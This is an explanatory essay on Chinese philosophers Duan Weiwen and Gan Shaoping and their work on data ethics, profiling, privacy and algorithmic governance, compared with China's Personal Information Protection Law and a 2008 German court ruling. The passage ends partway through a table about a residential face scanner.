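# Duan Weiwen and the CASS Institute of Philosophy on data ethics, privacy and algorithmic governance

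## Who are Duan Weiwen and the CASS Institute of Philosophy, and what have they written about data?

Duan Weiwen (段伟文) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology. Since the early 2000s he has written about how computer networks, data collection and algorithms affect people, much of it while working at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) in Beijing. This field is usually called data ethics, the study of how companies and governments should collect, analyse and act on information about people. Gan Shaoping (甘绍平), an ethicist at the same institute, has worked on what privacy is and how much protection it deserves.

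Chinese lawmakers took up the same subjects in the same period. China passed its Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in August 2021, and its rules on recommendation algorithms, which select or rank what users see, took effect in March 2022.

### The academy and the state

CASS is the Chinese state's national research academy for the social sciences and humanities. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes CASS and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the country's two leading research institutes under the State Council, China's cabinet. The state also funds individual projects. Duan was chief researcher on one, a study of the "intelligence revolution" that ran from 2017 to 2022 with a grant from the National Social Science Fund, China's largest public fund for social science.

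The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass China's laws, and ministries and regulators issue the detailed rules. A philosopher at a state academy can submit a report, comment on a draft or sit on an expert panel, but officials decide what to do with the advice.

Some scholars are more closely involved in policymaking. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for "responsible AI", which a dedicated group of experts had drafted. The ministry's AI governance committee includes Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, alongside executives from the shopping company JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. But such principles are not statutes, and in 2021 MERICS left open how far even scholars like these could directly influence policy. It judged that the debate takes place within limits set by the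 party-state, but warned against treating every scholar's work as an instrument of the state. This is an outside view, but a sensible starting point, because a resemblance between Duan's writing and a Chinese law is not evidence that he influenced the law.

A July 2026 news brief on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌*, reported that CASS had opened an ethics review committee and issued trial norms for AI-assisted research. These internal rules cover scholars' working methods and place no duties on shopping apps or police departments.

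The academy also has a separate Institute of Law, whose scholars study the wording and interpretation of statutes and are the natural people to ask what a clause requires. Duan and Gan ask whether a practice is acceptable, and the answer may be the same whether or not the law permits it. Their essays are not legal opinions or statements of a CASS position.

### Duan's career

Duan took a bachelor's degree in physics at Central China Normal University, then a master's and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University in Beijing, according to *Weiwen Duan*, the Berggruen Institute's profile of him as a former fellow. At the time of the fellowship, he directed the Institute of Philosophy's department for that subject and ran CASS's Research Center for Science, Technology and Society. He was also a deputy chairman of a national committee of big data experts.

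Duan held the fellowship in 2020–2021 at the Berggruen China Center, which Peking University and the Berggruen Institute had set up in 2018 to bring Chinese thinkers into discussion of global problems. His subject there was facial recognition, and he planned to lead the drafting of a comprehensive report that would draw on other societies' attitudes to the technology and on China's cultural and philosophical background. Facial recognition was controversial in China. In one 2019 survey cited by MERICS, over 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy violations as the technology spread. In the same year, a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing it at the entrance, and won.

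Duan seems to have since moved to other units within CASS. In November 2022, China Daily's *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference* (2022) still listed him as director of the Research Center for Science, Technology and Society. The most recent description is in 杨 (2026), *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a July 2026 report by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) and a team at Fudan University in Shanghai. Its notes on advisers list Duan as a researcher at two other CASS bodies, one for promoting cultural development and one for promoting research on artificial intelligence, and do not mention the Institute of Philosophy.

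### The writings on data, in order

Duan's interest in the subject is older than the phrase "big data". He published *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* in 2002, a year after a book on technology and everyday life. The works that bear most directly on data are these:

- 2008: a book chapter on information ethics, 段, *超越“知识—权力”结构的信息伦理反思* ("Reflections on information ethics beyond the knowledge-power structure"). Duan looks at how control of information and control of people reinforce each other online.
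- 2020: *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* (信息文明的伦理基础), a book from Shanghai People's Press.
- 2022: an English-language article, Duan (2022), *Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society*, about a society that runs on the analysis of people's behaviour by data and algorithms.
- 2024: a paper on the responsible and accountable governance of large AI models in finance, which opens the March issue of the journal 智能社会研究 (2024) (its name means "research on the intelligent society").
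- 2026: a place among the eleven advisers to the Fudan report on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

The 2022 article is probably an English version of one Duan published in Chinese in 2020. Wang Shijun, a scholar in Nanjing who writes in the same 2024 issue of 智能社会研究, cites a Chinese article by Duan from that year with practically the same title, and another from 2019 on the arrival of the "analysis society". The English text appeared in June 2022, after both the PIPL and the algorithm rules, but if it is a version of the 2020 article, Duan published the core of the argument before China had either. It should then be read as a diagnosis of data practices in general rather than a commentary on the new rules.

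The listed works also become more specific over time. The 2008 chapter is about "information space" as a whole and draws on Heidegger, Foucault and Baudrillard. By 2024 Duan was writing about one technology in one industry. This fits MERICS's report that he often says innovation moves faster than ethics, and that the remedy is targeted work on specific uses of a technology, with public participation and oversight, rather than abstract prescriptions.

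Duan advised on the Fudan report but did not write it. Twelve other people did, and his name appears only in the list of advisers in the English edition, Yang (2026), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. The writers distinguish two kinds of risk. "Empirical" risks come with today's AI and include misinformation and the information cocoon, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for the narrowing of what people see when they receive only what they already like. "Existential" risks, in the philosophical sense, come with superintelligence and concern changes in the human way of being. The writers think the usual routine of identifying, measuring and managing risks cannot catch them.

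Their remedy is a kind of contract between people and machines. An AI system that detects an ethical conflict it cannot resolve would pause and pass the question to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. 杨 and his co-writers imagine a system ordered both to enter a private home to save a life and never to enter one, to protect privacy. Nothing in the report ties this mechanism, or any other thesis, to Duan personally, so it is better evidence of his associates' views than of his own views on data.

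### Gan Shaoping, and whether there is a school

Gan was one of three editors of the 2008 volume on applied ethics that included Duan's chapter. Gan's contribution to data ethics is a theory of privacy with a protected core, the innermost part of a person's private life, which he calls "absolute privacy".

The Institute of Philosophy's writers do not form a single school, and Duan and Gan have no common doctrine even though they share a book. Duan starts from technology and power and asks what happens to people when others can analyse and steer them, while Gan starts from the individual and asks which parts of a life others must leave alone. The two positions can be combined, and in places they support each other, but neither follows from the other. A reader could accept Gan's account of privacy and still find Duan's use of Heidegger and Foucault unhelpful.

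### From a tap on a screen to a decision

Both men write about processes that are mostly invisible to the people involved. For example, a woman opens an ordinary shopping app on the bus, searches for hand cream, spends forty seconds looking at a pram, and buys nothing.

The app has already recorded the search, the taps, the length of the pause, the time of day, the type of phone and perhaps the location. This is behavioural data, a record of what a person did, and one can learn little from it alone.

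Next a program combines the record with her earlier purchases and attaches labels to her account that she didn't enter herself, such as "probably expecting a child" or "waits for discounts". Together the labels make up a profile. Xu Ke, a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics, described this step at a forum reported in the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*. Xu said the program infers a person's occupation, finances, health, education, tastes, credit and behaviour to answer the question "who are you?"

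The program then uses the profile to predict what she will do, by checking what similar users did in the past. If 30 out of every 100 of them bought a pram within a month, it gives her a score of 0.3. That score is the rate for the group, though she will either buy a pram or not. If she was looking for a present for her sister, the label behind the score was already wrong.

Finally, the app uses the score to move prams to the top of her screen. It may also send her a coupon, or withhold one if she is likely to buy anyway. If the company also lends money, a similar score can set her credit limit. Xu distinguishes these last cases from the first. A personalised recommendation chooses which content, goods or prices to show someone. In automated decision-making, the program settles a matter without human intervention, and the result can grant a benefit or take away a right. Some automated decisions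 don't need a profile. A camera that fines a driver for running a red light reacts to a single act. Xu contrasts this with the health QR code of the Covid years, which relied on a personal profile.

Her response to the row of prams also becomes new data. Xu points out that a program that caters to people's tastes also shapes those tastes without their noticing. This makes the app's predictions hard to check. If she buys a pram, the app records a success, though she may have bought it partly because the app showed her so many.

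Wang, drawing on the German sociologist Christoph Kucklick, reports that a program could use public Facebook "likes" to determine a user's sexual orientation with 88 percent accuracy and to guess whether a user had bought drugs with 75 percent accuracy. Predictions this accurate are commercially valuable, but across millions of accounts the program still misjudges a great many people. Political campaigns use personal data too. Wang writes that a data team of 300 for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign kept files on 166 million American voters, with 10,000 to 20,000 items on each.

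### Privacy and personal information

People often use these two terms interchangeably, but the arguments that follow require distinguishing between them.

Privacy is a person's interest in keeping their home, body, intimate relationships and private correspondence free from other people's observation and interference. Personal information is any recorded information that relates to an identified or identifiable person.

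Privacy and personal information overlap, but each covers cases that the other does not. The office telephone number on a business card is personal information, but nobody considers it private. A neighbour who stares through a bedroom window invades someone's privacy without recording anything. The two therefore need different rules. Privacy rules mostly need to keep other people out. People often hand over personal information willingly, such as an address so that a shop can deliver a parcel, so the rules for personal information need to cover what else the shop may do with the address, for how long, and whether it is correct. Duan's 2008 chapter treats information privacy as one of several rights that people have online, alongside access to information and information security.

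The distinction gets harder to hold in practice, as the shopping app shows. The woman's forty seconds on a pram page are mundane personal information, and she might not mind who knew about them. A pregnancy she has not yet told her family about is clearly private, but the program can infer it from a collection of such details.

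## What does Duan think is wrong with using data to analyse and steer people?

In cases like the pram, Duan objects both to the program's guess about the woman and to the company's use of that guess to steer her. He developed these objections in his 2008 chapter, which is mostly about power, and his 2022 article on the "intelligent analysis society", which adds an argument about error.

### A world made computable

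Duan's 2008 chapter starts from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's argument that modern technology makes everything, including people, appear as a stock of resources waiting for use. Duan applies this to "information space", his term for the internet, mobile networks and similar places. People extract information from everything they can know about and convert it into computable symbols and digits, which lets them prepare for events and control them in real time. Knowledge also becomes separated from the person who had it. For example, a teacher's way of explaining fractions becomes a file that a company can sell without the teacher.

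Duan sees information space as a place where people live as well as a storehouse. They search it for what matters to them and share things for others to find. A forum for parents of deaf children, for example, is a shared place as well as a database. But others have largely set the terms on which people meet there. Duan calls the ability to set these terms "worldmaking power", and thinks it can reshape what people pay attention to and how they deal with one another while looking legitimate.

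He calls the arrangement behind this power the knowledge-power structure. The idea comes from Auguste Comte, who held that knowledge serves foresight and foresight serves power, and Michel Foucault, who argued that modern knowledge works as a form of discipline. Foucault's model was the panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch any cell without the prisoners knowing when he is looking. Duan's version has no fixed line between guards and prisoners, because everyone in information space is both subject and object. A man who looks up his new neighbour online, for example, leaves a record of the search for someone else to analyse.

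People do not watch on equal terms, though, and Duan explains the inequality with two feedback loops:

- **The technology spiral.** New information technology makes people want more of it, which speeds up its development. Each round strengthens the companies that supply the technology and services.
- **The market spiral.** Once a network has enough users, each newcomer makes it more valuable to the others and makes staying out more costly. Duan cites Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's total value grows with the square of the number of users, so that doubling the users quadruples the value.

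Duan argues that suppliers keep control of what users make valuable by joining, because the market spiral operates on top of the technology spiral. The market spiral alone seems to favour ordinary users, since they create the value. His argument requires only that value rise with the number of users, not with the exact square of that number, which assumes that every connection is worth the same.

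The spirals can also reverse. MySpace, the largest social network of the mid-2000s, lost its users to Facebook within a few years, and each departure made it less useful to those who stayed. The case is evidence against the idea that any particular company is safe. It is much weaker evidence against Duan's claim that ordinary users rarely gain control, because the users who left MySpace did not gain any.

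Duan describes an indirect kind of control that seldom involves orders. In his account, the information industry manufactures desires and turns people's attention into wealth for a small group. He sees a political harm in this, since people absorbed in their desires stop asking whether the powers over them are legitimate and fair.

### Filtering, and what Duan proposed in 2008

Duan also discusses "information barriers", the controls that a rigid, pyramid-shaped power structure places on what people can find and publish. He grants that stronger filtering, or even a panopticon in information space, can help keep information secure, but he has three reservations. Filtering may block neutral information and new ways of producing knowledge. It generally doesn't block corrosive entertainment, because too many interests are involved. Consumers also end up paying for the filtering.

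These objections are cautious. Duan names no country or filtering system, and he does not argue that people have a right to read what a censor would remove. But his point about entertainment is a stronger criticism than it seems, because if filters block neutral information and let profitable rubbish through, they do a poor job even of protecting the public.

Duan's remedy begins with information rights, which include privacy, access, security, publishing, intellectual property and cultural diversity. He treats all of them as, at least, rights against interference. The people and organisations that hold these rights also have information responsibility, which means they are accountable for what they do online. Judging an online act requires considering its likely short-term and long-term effects, both in information space and outside it.

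Duan then borrows from environmental justice to argue that people now depend on information space as they depend on a natural environment, so they need to have and use information to survive. He concludes that information rights should count as natural rights or basic human rights. Some, such as access, might even become positive rights, which require someone to provide what the right covers, not just avoid blocking it.

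Duan first describes information rights as the outcome of mutual checks and compromise among those involved, and then as rights grounded in human need. A compromise reflects bargaining power, and by his own account the suppliers have most of it. Grounding the rights in need avoids that problem, but then someone must have a duty to meet the need. Duan doesn't say whether the telephone company, the local government or the state owes a connection to a village without one.

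Duan proposes that online communities govern themselves. Members start from a rough consensus, write some rules, and negotiate new ones when a conflict comes up that the rules don't cover. This works only if the community has a way to hold the discussion and a source of ethical guidance.

The last part of Duan's remedy is an ethics of the self. He thinks life in information space is basically a person alone in front of a screen, so he recommends self-reflection and self-management, close to what Foucault called "technologies of the self". He sets out two principles for pursuing happiness online. People must not obstruct others' legitimate pursuit of happiness, and they must not let enjoyment now damage their own capacity to develop and be happy later.

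This seems too weak for the problem Duan diagnoses. If two self-reinforcing spirals keep suppliers in charge, a user who reflects carefully every evening is better off but does not stop them. Duan's partial answer is that grassroots power should check hierarchical power. He points to consumer campaigns, public comment and the exposure of hidden information as areas where the internet had already given ordinary people more power. The chapter leaves open how far such campaigns can succeed against the owner of the network they run on.

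### The 2022 argument

By 2022 Duan had turned from the spaces people use to the analysis of the people themselves. Duan gives the argument of the later article in a compressed abstract, which comes out roughly as follows when numbered:

1. People increasingly use data to record and influence behaviour.
2. A society built on this practice runs and governs itself by analysing behaviour with data and algorithms.
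3. Surveillance of this kind is "speculative cognition": it guesses at people from data.
4. It may therefore misread them and interfere improperly with their agency, their capacity to act on their own decisions.
5. So there is an urgent need to set boundaries against possible abuse.
6. Social computing, meanwhile, calculates behaviour in order to influence it.
7. So the value of human behaviour becomes a problem that needs examining in its own right.
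8. Machine cognition and engineering habits of thought may also challenge human nature as people build such a society.
9. So there is an urgent need for an "ethical reflection arc" that can restrict and correct abuse.

The step from 3 to 4 is sound, since a guess can be wrong. Step 5 also needs a moral premise that the abstract doesn't state, that people have a claim not to be misread or steered in certain ways. Most readers will accept that premise, but the argument also depends heavily on the word "improperly" in step 4, which implies that some interference is proper.

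The English of step 7 is awkward, but it probably means that anyone who sets out to adjust people's behaviour already has an idea of good behaviour and needs to defend it. A city that scores drivers on "smoothness" has decided that smooth driving matters more than, say, stopping to help a stranded motorist, and running the program can't show whether that decision is right.

Duan's use of "social computing" is also narrower than the field's own. *社会计算与社会智能* (Meng Xiaofeng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a new style of research that merges social science with computer science, and lists causal inference, simulation and the management of global crises among its main challenges. A researcher who models how an epidemic spreads is doing social computing in this sense without adjusting anyone's behaviour. Duan's criticism applies once someone uses the model to change what people do. Meng and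 his colleagues are unlikely to be hostile to this criticism, since they also list data ethics and governance among the challenges.

Duan gives the ethical reflection arc a purpose in the abstract, but he doesn't specify who would operate it, what would trigger it, or whether it could switch a system off.

### How often a good system misreads people

Misreading people is a serious problem even when a system is very good, as an invented example shows. Suppose the police in a city of 1,000,000 people are looking for a trait that 1,000 residents have. Their system correctly flags 99 percent of those who have it and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

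The system correctly flags 990 people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 people. Only 990 of the 10,980 people flagged, or about 9 percent, have the trait. An officer who trusts the system will be wrong about ten people for each one he is right about.

The trouble comes from rarity. If 200,000 people had the trait, the same system would produce 198,000 correct flags and 8,000 false ones, and about 96 percent of the flags would be right. With the rare trait, the police need a far lower rate of false flags to get a similar result:

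| Share of the others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged people who have the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 990 | about 100 | 91% |

The 9,990 false flags are a nuisance if each one only leads a clerk to read a file again, but they are a scandal if each one puts someone in a cell for the night.

The errors will also affect some people more than others. In *Hermeneutical Injustice in Contemporary Social Science Research*, Bai and Guo argue that researchers who trust big data too much can wrong disadvantaged people who are missing from the data. They take the term "hermeneutical injustice" from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who uses it for the harm people suffer when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of their experience. Bai and Guo are writing about social science, but an agency that knows people only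 through their phones would face a similar problem with an old man who doesn't own one.

Data can give a misleading picture of a person even when every item is correct. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance*, point out that a government program splits a resident into attributes rather than dealing with her as a whole person. It selects different attributes for each purpose, on the assumption that each selection represents her accurately. The tax office's and housing office's records of a nurse may both be true and still leave out the reason she missed a payment.

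### Would better prediction remove the wrong?

As the table shows, better prediction would remove a good deal of the misreading, but probably not all of it. Zhang Qingxiong (2018) gives the general reason in *大数据时代社会科学方法论探讨*, which is that predictions from a database of any size are based on the past, and the future is open. A man with twenty years of late payments may start paying on time in the month his daughter is born.

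Making a prediction can also help make it true, as with the row of prams. Zhang and Li describe a case with higher stakes, in which police software marks "hot spots" based on past arrests. If it wrongly marks a quiet district as dangerous, the police send more patrols there, find more offences and make more arrests. Those arrests go back into the program as new data, and they make the prediction look correct to anyone who checks it against arrest figures.

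Zhang and Li go further and argue that an efficient, accurate program makes injustice worse in an unequal society, because the data already contain the inequality. This is too strong as a general rule. A program that accurately identifies poor families could be used to send them money as easily as to refuse them loans. But they are right that accuracy alone doesn't make the use of a prediction fair.

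If the predictions were perfect, the complaint about misreading people would disappear, but the complaint about steering them would remain. If anything, it would get stronger, since someone who knows exactly which message will influence a person can steer them more reliably. Li Liwen (2020), in *人工智能时代精准治理的隐忧与风险*, worries about this kind of success. He argues that government tailored to each individual makes life comfortable, and that comfortable people keep what confirms their preferences and shut out the rest, until their capacity for criticism weakens. This psychological prediction would need evidence to establish it, but it doesn't depend on the system making mistakes.

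Yang Jian, a legal scholar at Nanjing Normal University, argues in *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构* (2022) that using data to steer people cannot be defended by saying it leaves them healthier, safer and better served. He thinks that claim is false and cannot justify the change in who holds power over whom. On his view, AI has altered the balance of domination in a democratic relationship, so that those who exercise force no longer have enough justification for it.

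Still, steering can't be wrong in every case. A university that correctly predicted which students would drop out could write to them, explain the prediction and offer a grant. It could also quietly hide the harder courses from them to improve its graduation figures. Both plans use the same accurate prediction to steer students, but only the second looks like an abuse, because the students who get the letter know what is going on and can refuse.

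The 2022 abstract contains no test for telling such cases apart, but the 2008 chapter contains part of one. Duan objected there to influence that exploits human weaknesses and draws people's attention away from the power behind it. The hidden courses do the second of these things, and the letter does neither. The two texts make a better argument together than either does alone, although Duan may not have meant them to be combined.

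### Companies and the state

Duan's criticism of data collection applies in principle to governments, while much other criticism is about shopping and advertising. His 2008 list of those with a stake in information space includes users, service providers, government departments and the state, and he says that whoever has the advantage in knowledge and power dominates. His analysis society is one in which people use data to govern as well as to do business. But he writes about this in general terms and doesn't accuse any Chinese agency of wrongdoing.

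DataEthics.eu's *China's Algorithm of Oppression* (2019) reports on an app that Human Rights Watch obtained and reverse-engineered. According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, use the app to watch and categorise the local population, and its code revealed the criteria they apply. If that is right, the app is speculative cognition backed by police power, and Duan's argument applies to it whether or not he had it in mind. Unlike a shopper who dislikes her recommendations, residents can't opt out by deleting an app.

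Company data and state data are also hard to keep apart. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), an American foundation that promotes democracy abroad and is funded mainly by Congress, warns that new consumer technologies such as virtual reality let companies infer and perhaps influence people's mental states, and that Chinese laws in effect guarantee the state access to the data. The foundation is an advocate, not a neutral observer. What the law allows Chinese agencies to do with personal information needs to be discussed separately.

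Wang Xixin, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* (2025) that when Chinese agencies build their digital systems with private firms, part of the state's power to make public decisions also passes to the firms, and nobody clearly answers for it. Zhang and Li see a similar pattern in blame, where the firm that designed a program can call it a neutral tool while the office that used it takes the criticism. Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun conclude in *数字权力的“第三领域”属性* (2026) that the old division into public and private power no longer fits, and that digital power belongs to a "third realm". Duan's 2008 structure, which covers both companies and the state, suits these findings fairly well, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of them to hold responsible.

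Zhang and Li propose a more definite remedy than Duan's reflection arc. They want people affected by a government algorithm to help decide where and how officials use it, under public supervision. They admit that disadvantaged people may lack a voice in these discussions, and that their own proposals are a direction and not yet a working plan.

### Officials guess too

An obvious reply to Duan is that human officials also guess. A benefits clerk decides in ten minutes, from an applicant's manner and a thin file, whether she is lying, and he may be tired, prejudiced or a friend of her landlord. If the program is at fault because it speculates, so is the clerk, and replacing the program with him may make the decisions worse.

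Chinese administration offers some support for this. Central bodies have encouraged the use of software to guide officials' discretion, for instance in environmental enforcement. Liu Xing (2022), in *行政裁量中的技术控制*, finds that such systems make decisions more consistent, so two factories with the same leak are more likely to get the same fine. But Liu argues that the systems can also lead to unjust decisions in individual cases, because a fixed format fits some cases badly and officials fall into the habit of following it. For example, a factory that leaked because a flood broke its tank may still get the standard fine.

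The reply refutes any claim that machine surveillance is wrong simply because it guesses, but it is a weaker objection to the demand for limits and correction. A faulty program can repeat one mistake across a whole province, affecting far more people than a prejudiced clerk could misjudge at his desk. People may also be less inclined to dispute the program's decisions, as Zhang and Li note that the public tends to accept automated decisions more readily because they seem free of human bias. However, a mistake that a program makes every time is easier to find and fix than the inconsistent errors of a thousand clerks, provided that somebody is looking for it. Clerks' guesses therefore need checking too, and the check on a program has to be in place before it is used on a million people.

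### What changed between 2008 and 2022

Duan worried about prediction and control from the beginning. In 2008 he was already quoting Comte on foresight and describing a world made computable so that it could be controlled in real time. But the typical victim in the chapter is a user who is captivated by the industry and kept from information by barriers, while in the article it is a person under observation, whom a system may misread and redirect even if she hasn't looked for anything.

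Responsibility for the remedy also seems to have shifted. In 2008 users had much of it, since they were to govern their communities and themselves. In 2022 Duan asks for limits on the technology and a way to correct its abuse, which better suits a problem that individuals can't see, let alone manage. The newer remedy is much less detailed, at least in the abstract. The abstract doesn't mention information rights, but it is only one paragraph, so the omission doesn't show that he gave them up.

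Duan was milder in public. In remarks that China Daily printed in November 2022, five months after the article came out, he said that data and algorithms had caused "many unprecedented value conflicts and ethical choices". He called for dialogue across disciplines and cultures and did not mention restrictions.

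## What is privacy for, and does China's personal information law protect it?

Duan wants limits on what others may do with data about people, but he doesn't say which parts of a person's life need the most protection. Gan Shaoping (2022) addresses that question in *隐私的层级结构与伦理向度* ("The hierarchical structure and ethical dimension of privacy"), published in December, thirteen months after the PIPL took effect.

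### Gan's theory

Gan starts from the division between public and private life in modern societies. He calls privacy a precondition of freedom and a mark of a person's standing as a subject, someone with a life of their own. For example, a man thinking of leaving his church can't weigh the matter freely if the congregation reads every draft of his resignation letter.

Gan complains of an "ethical lag", in which human rights treaties and many constitutions already protect privacy but ethicists have done little to explain it. This leaves courts with an ambiguous concept and too much room for interpretation. To remedy this, he sorts privacy in two ways.

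He first divides privacy into three fields: space (such as a bedroom), information (such as a medical record) and decisions (such as whom to marry). He then grades it from shallow to deep and from relative to absolute. He thinks the absolute core deserves the strongest protection the state can give.

Gan proposes an objective and a subjective criterion for deciding what counts as private. These can conflict, as with a man who is secretive about his shoe size. Relying on his feelings would let anyone make anything private by minding enough, while relying on common opinion would leave people with unusual sensitivities unprotected. Gan doesn't say in the abstract which criterion should take priority.

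In the abstract, Gan also promises reasons for protecting absolute privacy most strongly but does not state them. His premises suggest an argument. If privacy matters because freedom depends on it, the parts of privacy that freedom depends on most deserve the most protection. People can live freely when others know their phone number, but hardly when others can watch their intimate life. This supports very strong protection, but Gan needs a further premise to make it absolute. Perhaps it is that the core of privacy would soon disappear if it could be weighed against other interests, because one person's diary will always seem to matter little compared with the safety of a whole city.

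A drawback of grounding privacy in freedom is that it suggests privacy would be worth nothing to someone who could be free without it. Chen Jinghui (2022), a legal scholar at Renmin University, argues instead in *隐私的价值独特性* that privacy has a value of its own, and that denying this damages people's dignity as human beings. Gan probably wants both foundations, since he also places privacy among the core values of human nature.

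### A right with a German source

Gan also supports a new fundamental right to the "credibility and integrity" of information technology systems. His abstract doesn't name a source, but the wording closely matches a right to "confidentiality and integrity" that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008). Gan's word, 可信性, is closer to "trustworthiness", which is broader than confidentiality because a system can keep data confidential and still be unreliable.

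The case concerned a law that let the domestic intelligence agency of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, secretly break into computers. A journalist, a politician and several lawyers were among those who challenged it. The court found that existing rights left a gap:

- The secrecy of telecommunications protects messages on their way, but not files stored on a laptop afterwards.
- The inviolability of the home protects rooms, and an agency can break into a laptop wherever it happens to be.
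- The right to decide about one's own data deals with particular acts of collection, whereas someone inside a computer can read almost everything at once.

The court struck the power down. It still allowed secret searches, but only where there were factual signs of a specific danger to life, limb, liberty or a public interest of similar weight. It also required, in principle, a judge's order, and safeguards for the "core of private life". In a 2004 ruling on the bugging of homes, the same court had held that the state may not weigh this core against other interests. The German core therefore closely resembles Gan's absolute privacy, and the state may enter the wider area around it under conditions.

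### The home and the platform

Gan notes in his English abstract that feminists attacked the concept of privacy in the 1970s. They objected that the distinction between public and private life had kept police and courts out of the home, where some husbands beat their wives. The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon later argued that legal privacy protected men's power over women. Gan relies on the same distinction, so he needs to answer these objections.

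He has an answer if privacy belongs to persons and not to households. A wife then has privacy against her husband, including over her letters, her body and the decision whether to have a child. Her husband cannot count his violence towards her as part of his private life. But then the home can't be absolutely private, because the police must sometimes enter it to protect someone inside.

Yu Chengfeng (2023), a legal scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, argues in *数字时代隐私权的社会理论重构* that privacy law still assumes that individuals can judge the consequences of disclosing information, that there is a clear boundary between the individual and society, and that personal information is distinct from other information. Large platforms undermine all three assumptions.

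Nobody can foresee what a company will infer after combining one person's data with everyone else's, and the company designs the screen on which people make their choices. Its programs also sort people into groups, often without needing their identities, so an advertiser can reach new parents without knowing their names. Even a perfectly informed and rational person controls only their own data, and people who disclose a lot make it easier to guess about those who disclose nothing.

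Yu adds that although the total harm to society is large, the harm to each person may be too small, and its cause too hard to trace, for a lawsuit. He therefore treats privacy as partly a public good, like roads or a clean environment. He wants to combine individual rights and public discussion with market incentives, state regulation, risk management, rules for particular settings such as medicine, and shared liability among connected firms. Under shared liability, a victim could claim compensation without proving which firm was at fault, and the firms would split the cost afterwards. Yu admits that pooling risks this way could make developers careless.

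Yu's criticism is much stronger against individual consent than against a protected core. A ban on cameras in changing rooms, for example, works even if no customer understands data processing. Yu also says that individual and social protection overlap and depend on each other, so he and Gan can both be right.

Gan's scale should, however, grade what others can infer as well as what they collect, because shallow details can reveal something deep when combined. The shopping app inferred a pregnancy from such details, and the German court made the same point about data with little meaning on its own.

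### What the PIPL requires

Gan doesn't mention the PIPL in his abstract, so the comparison that follows is not his. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission as the principal drafters. DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law* (2021) records an unofficial draft from October 2019 by the scholars Zhang Xinbao and Ge Xin. Gan's paper appeared sixteen months after the law passed, too late to affect its text.

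According to the official English version, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), an organisation needs one of seven legal grounds to process personal information. Consent is the best known. The others are:

- a contract with the person, or staff management under lawful labour rules;
- a legal duty;
- a public health emergency, or an emergency threatening life, health or property;
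- news reporting and similar work in the public interest;
- reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public;
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations provide for.

Consent must be voluntary, explicit and fully informed, and people can withdraw it. A company may not turn away a customer who refuses, unless it needs the information to provide the service. But an organisation that can rely on one of the other six grounds doesn't need consent. The last of these is open-ended, because the State Council can add cases by regulation.

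Whatever its legal ground for handling personal information, an organisation must have a clear and reasonable purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires and normally keep the information no longer than necessary. Article 8 also requires it to avoid harming people through inaccurate or incomplete information, which partly addresses Duan's worry about misreading.

The law has stricter rules for "sensitive" information, whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity or seriously endanger their safety or property. Article 28 gives biometric data, religious beliefs, health, bank accounts and location tracking as examples, and includes all information about children under 14. An organisation needs a specific purpose, a real need and strict safeguards to handle such information. If it relies on consent, it must obtain that consent separately, not as part of its general terms.

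This resembles Gan's scale, but the law grades information by likely harm, whereas Gan grades privacy by how close it is to the centre of a person's life. A bank account number is legally sensitive but reveals little about its owner, and a ten-year-old's shoe size is sensitive only because of the child's age. Wang Liming (2022) also warns in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* that sensitive and private information overlap but are not the same, and need different protection. More importantly, the law has no equivalent of absolute privacy, because an organisation with a legal ground and a good enough reason can process even the most sensitive information.

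Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, and operators must post clear signs. They may use the images for other purposes only with separate consent.

People can also find out what an organisation holds about them, copy it, correct it and in some cases have it deleted. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, describes these as a bundle of rights that belong largely to public law. These rights mostly protect Gan's field of information. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, covers private space as part of a general right to privacy. The PIPL protects personal decisions only indirectly, for instance through Article 24 on automated decision-making.

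### A face scan at the gate

Suppose the manager of a housing compound with 1,000 residents replaces their key cards with a face scanner, saying it will keep burglars out. Yang Jian points out that a cheap camera can capture faces from a distance without anyone's cooperation. Residents can replace a stolen card, but a person who hands over a faceprint, Yang adds, has handed it over for life.

The scanner collects more than faces. Gan's abstract gives no examples for his scale, but one can place the system's information on it roughly as follows:

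| What the system can reveal | Likely depth on Gan's scale | Treatment under the PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| A resident's face | Shallow, since neighbours see it every day | Sensitive once the system uses it as biometric data |
| When she leaves and comes home | Deeper as the record grows | Probably sensitive if it amounts to location tracking |
| Who regularly stays the night | Deep, close to her intimate life | No class of its own, but sensitive if a leak could easily harm her dignity |

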